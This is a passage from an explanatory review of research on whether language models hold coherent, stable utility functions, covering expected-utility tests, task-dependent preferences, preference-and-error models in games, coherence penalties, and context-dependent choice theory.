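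In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, as the expected-utility rule requires. This held even when the models had to judge the odds themselves, as with a future election. The comparison tests the rule because the utility scale came from how reliably a model preferred one outcome to another, and nothing forced that scale to match the model's choices between gambles. The result does not show that any model follows the rule exactly.

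When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A model could do that simply because the same painting is the most famous in both contexts. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the network's internal activity with a simple linear formula. This is their only evidence about whether models compute with utilities, and it is indirect, since a network can carry information about how good an outcome is without using it to choose. A better test would be to change that activity and check whether the choice changes.

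The preference questions required an immediate "A" or "B". Whatever coherence the researchers found there, written deliberation did not produce it.

### Whether one utility function fits different tasks

*Utility Engineering* found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across seven languages, different option labels and long logs of unrelated programming work. Trhlik and colleagues object that unrelated text gives a model no reason to answer differently, whereas a real task might. When they varied the task, the broad order across categories of outcome stayed the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed.

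Their results also cast doubt on using questions with no stated task as a neutral baseline. On matters of opinion, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than their own average when writing a vlog, and lower when they had no task. A utility function fitted to questions without a task may therefore describe one end of a model's range rather than its middle. The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the largest number of significant differences between tasks (33 out of 60, against 15 for Llama 3.1 8B). Steadier answers could account for part of that gap.

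The scores in *Incoherent Values?* also vary widely between models. They show how often better versions of an outcome never did worse than poorer ones against a fixed alternative:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
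| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models and hurt GLM-4.5. Size was a poor guide to performance, since the middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest one in both columns. The researchers conclude that coherence does not emerge with scale, contrary to *Utility Engineering*. The two results can be reconciled, because each series has six steps and a single dip counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a dip rate of only about 8% per step would produce the overall average of 59.5%. Models can therefore have roughly the right order, which the utility equation captures, and still make many local mistakes.

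Reasoning also helped least where the models were least coherent. It raised GPT-5.4's score only from 7% to 10% on outcomes about religion, but from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species. The researchers suggest that training text contains much more disagreement about religion than about saving lives. A model reasoning about a disputed subject can find good arguments on several sides.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes that a language model may have several rankings of outcomes rather than one noisy ranking. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B the rest. Each ranking is coherent, yet overall the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The model's written reasoning might determine which ranking it uses, so that it is consistent within a response but inconsistent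 between responses. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how deliberation can look rational in every case without producing a single utility function.

If a utility function guides a model's behaviour in general, it should affect more than the model's answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among lives saved in different groups, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The judges preferred the entry written for a high-utility outcome over the one written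 for a low-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), close to the 50% expected by chance.

When the prompt urged the models to do their best, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve. The sponsor also had some effect, since entries written when the money would go to a harmful cause beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The null result shows that a utility function fitted to choices between outcomes can fail to predict what a model does when the same outcomes depend on its work. It doesn't prove that the models lack preferences, because a conscientious writer might do equally good work whichever charity benefits.

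### Separating preferences from mistakes

Choices in two tasks can also differ because a model makes different mistakes in them. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together. They had three models play three games with a scripted partner. Leaving out a constant, the utility of an outcome is

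U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_aY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_envE,

where X is the model's money, Y is the partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The weight θ_a is altruism, which is 0 for a player who ignores the partner's money and 0.5 for one who counts both equally.

Suppose a token paid into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner. A selfish player loses 0.6 by contributing. A player with θ_a = 0.5 gains 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. Someone who contributes nothing may therefore be selfish, but may also be careless or may have forgotten that the partner copies earlier moves. To allow for this, the probability of each action a is

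P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(a) + ωp_one(a)] + ε/n.

The player picks at random among the n actions with probability ε. Otherwise, the player looks one round ahead with probability ω and considers all the remaining rounds with probability 1 − ω. The player is more likely to choose better actions under both kinds of planning. The model also has terms for discounting the future and for repeating the previous move.

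When the prompt did not tell the models what to value, their preferences depended on the task. In 15 separate choice tests, such as dividing money, all three models valued the partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. Short-sightedness can't explain the difference, because it persisted in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

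Preferences carried over better between games. Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 sets of instructions about what to value, fitted the equations to one game, and predicted choices in the others. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. But the models had the same instructions in every game, so some of this stability came from the prompt. Even so, models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.88 in one game, 0.99 in another and 0.42 in the third.

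This is limited support for a stable utility function and little evidence of how the models decide. Abels and colleagues point out that their choice rule can fit the choices of a model that never computes the values in that rule. They also acknowledge that fitting preferences and mistakes together does not separate them uniquely, since weak concern for others and poor planning can produce the same moves.

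### Measuring coherence and training for it

Developers could also train models to be coherent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes tests that need no correct answers, only a model's own responses to invented problems. Each test rests on a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's but works with a finite set of answers, and each gives a penalty that could serve as a score or a training signal:

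- Probabilities: if a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain 50%, someone can sell it a $1 bet on each for $1.10 in total and pay out only $1. The penalty is the guaranteed profit per dollar of bets, here 5 cents.
- Budgets: a model has $10. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. When the prices swap, it buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. Each time it could have had the other basket for $8, so no sensible utility function explains both purchases. The index of consistency is 0.8, and the penalty is 0.2.
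- Both together: a model divides money between bets on rain and on dry weather. If it puts more on rain in one round and more on dry weather in another, rain must not have been relatively dearer in the first of them.

These tests are exact, so if a model passes, no further test of the same answers could show that it violates the standard. However, Andrews reports no experiments and seems to know of no one who has run the combined test on a language model.

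A model that always spent its whole budget on apples would get a perfect score, because its choices fit a utility function that values only apples. Training on the penalty alone could therefore teach a simple, rigid rule instead of better judgment, and Andrews stresses that a coherent model can still have terrible goals. The proposal also gives the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and does not require consistency between roles. A pass would therefore show that the model's choices satisfy the conditions within a role, but not that one utility function fits all its tasks. The tests would penalise framing effects, because they require consistency across different wordings of the same problem.

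### When context should matter

Some choices depend on context for good reason. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who politely avoids the largest slice of cake and takes the second largest. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, the guest takes the medium one. Without the large slice, the medium one is the largest, so the guest takes the small one. Adding the large slice therefore raises the medium slice's share from 0% to 100%, the largest possible violation of regularity. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept tea at an acquaintance's house but would leave if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because that offer is evidence about the host.

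Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, build a theory that covers such cases. Each option has many properties, and the chooser attends to some of them and takes the option with the best combination. Write P(x, K) for the properties of option x in context K, and M(K) for the properties that matter to the chooser in that context. The chooser then sees x as

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K),

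the properties that x has and that matter. A single ranking of such combinations determines the choice.

Context can affect an option's properties or which of those properties the chooser cares about. The polite guest always cares about the same properties, but one of them, not being the largest slice, depends on the other slices. Another guest cares about size only when the smell of chocolate is in the air. Dietrich and List associate the first kind of dependence with sophisticated choice and the second with bounded rationality, though with exceptions. In *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), they give "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as an example of framing, where two descriptions of one property can prompt different responses.

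In a reason-based account, verbal deliberation comes closer to expected-utility maximisation when it makes a model give the same properties the same weights each time, as calculating from stated odds does.

The theory could excuse too much. "Listed first" is also a property that depends on the context, and a model that always picks the first option cares about it very consistently. Dietrich and List therefore warn against allowing every logically possible property. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has the same weakness. If taking a slice politely and taking it greedily are different outcomes, the guest satisfies the axioms after all, but if every change of context creates new outcomes, nobody can ever violate them. A reasonable limit is to count a property only if the person for whom the model is choosing would still care about it after noticing its influence. Under that limit, the defence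 covers the main effects unevenly:

| Change in context | What it might legitimately convey | When the defence works |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping for a treat or a replacement | What the shopper wants | Usually |
| An added decoy or extreme option | The normal range of prices and quality | When the chooser doesn't know the range |
| Gain or loss wording | A fact that the other wording leaves out | When the two descriptions aren't equivalent |
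| Order of evidence | That a later statement corrects an earlier one | When the speaker chose the order |
| Order of options | That someone has ranked them | Rarely |
| Choosing or pricing | A chance to bargain | Not when the best price to state is the true one |

Decoys are the most debatable case, because a shopper who knows nothing about cameras can learn something from seeing what else is on sale. But Simonson and Tversky's participants had already seen all the cameras, and the recruiter in Valkanova and Yordanov's experiment had every candidate's qualifications, so they learned nothing new about the other options from the added ones. To check whether information explains a decoy effect in a language model, researchers could describe the whole market first, or tell the model that they had picked the extra option at random, and if the effect persisted, it would be hard to defend as rational.

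Option order has almost no defence, except where the order may itself be a recommendation, as on a shop page.

Preference reversals are no easier to defend. The student Lichtenstein interviewed had a reason for each answer, but together the answers left him open to losing money.
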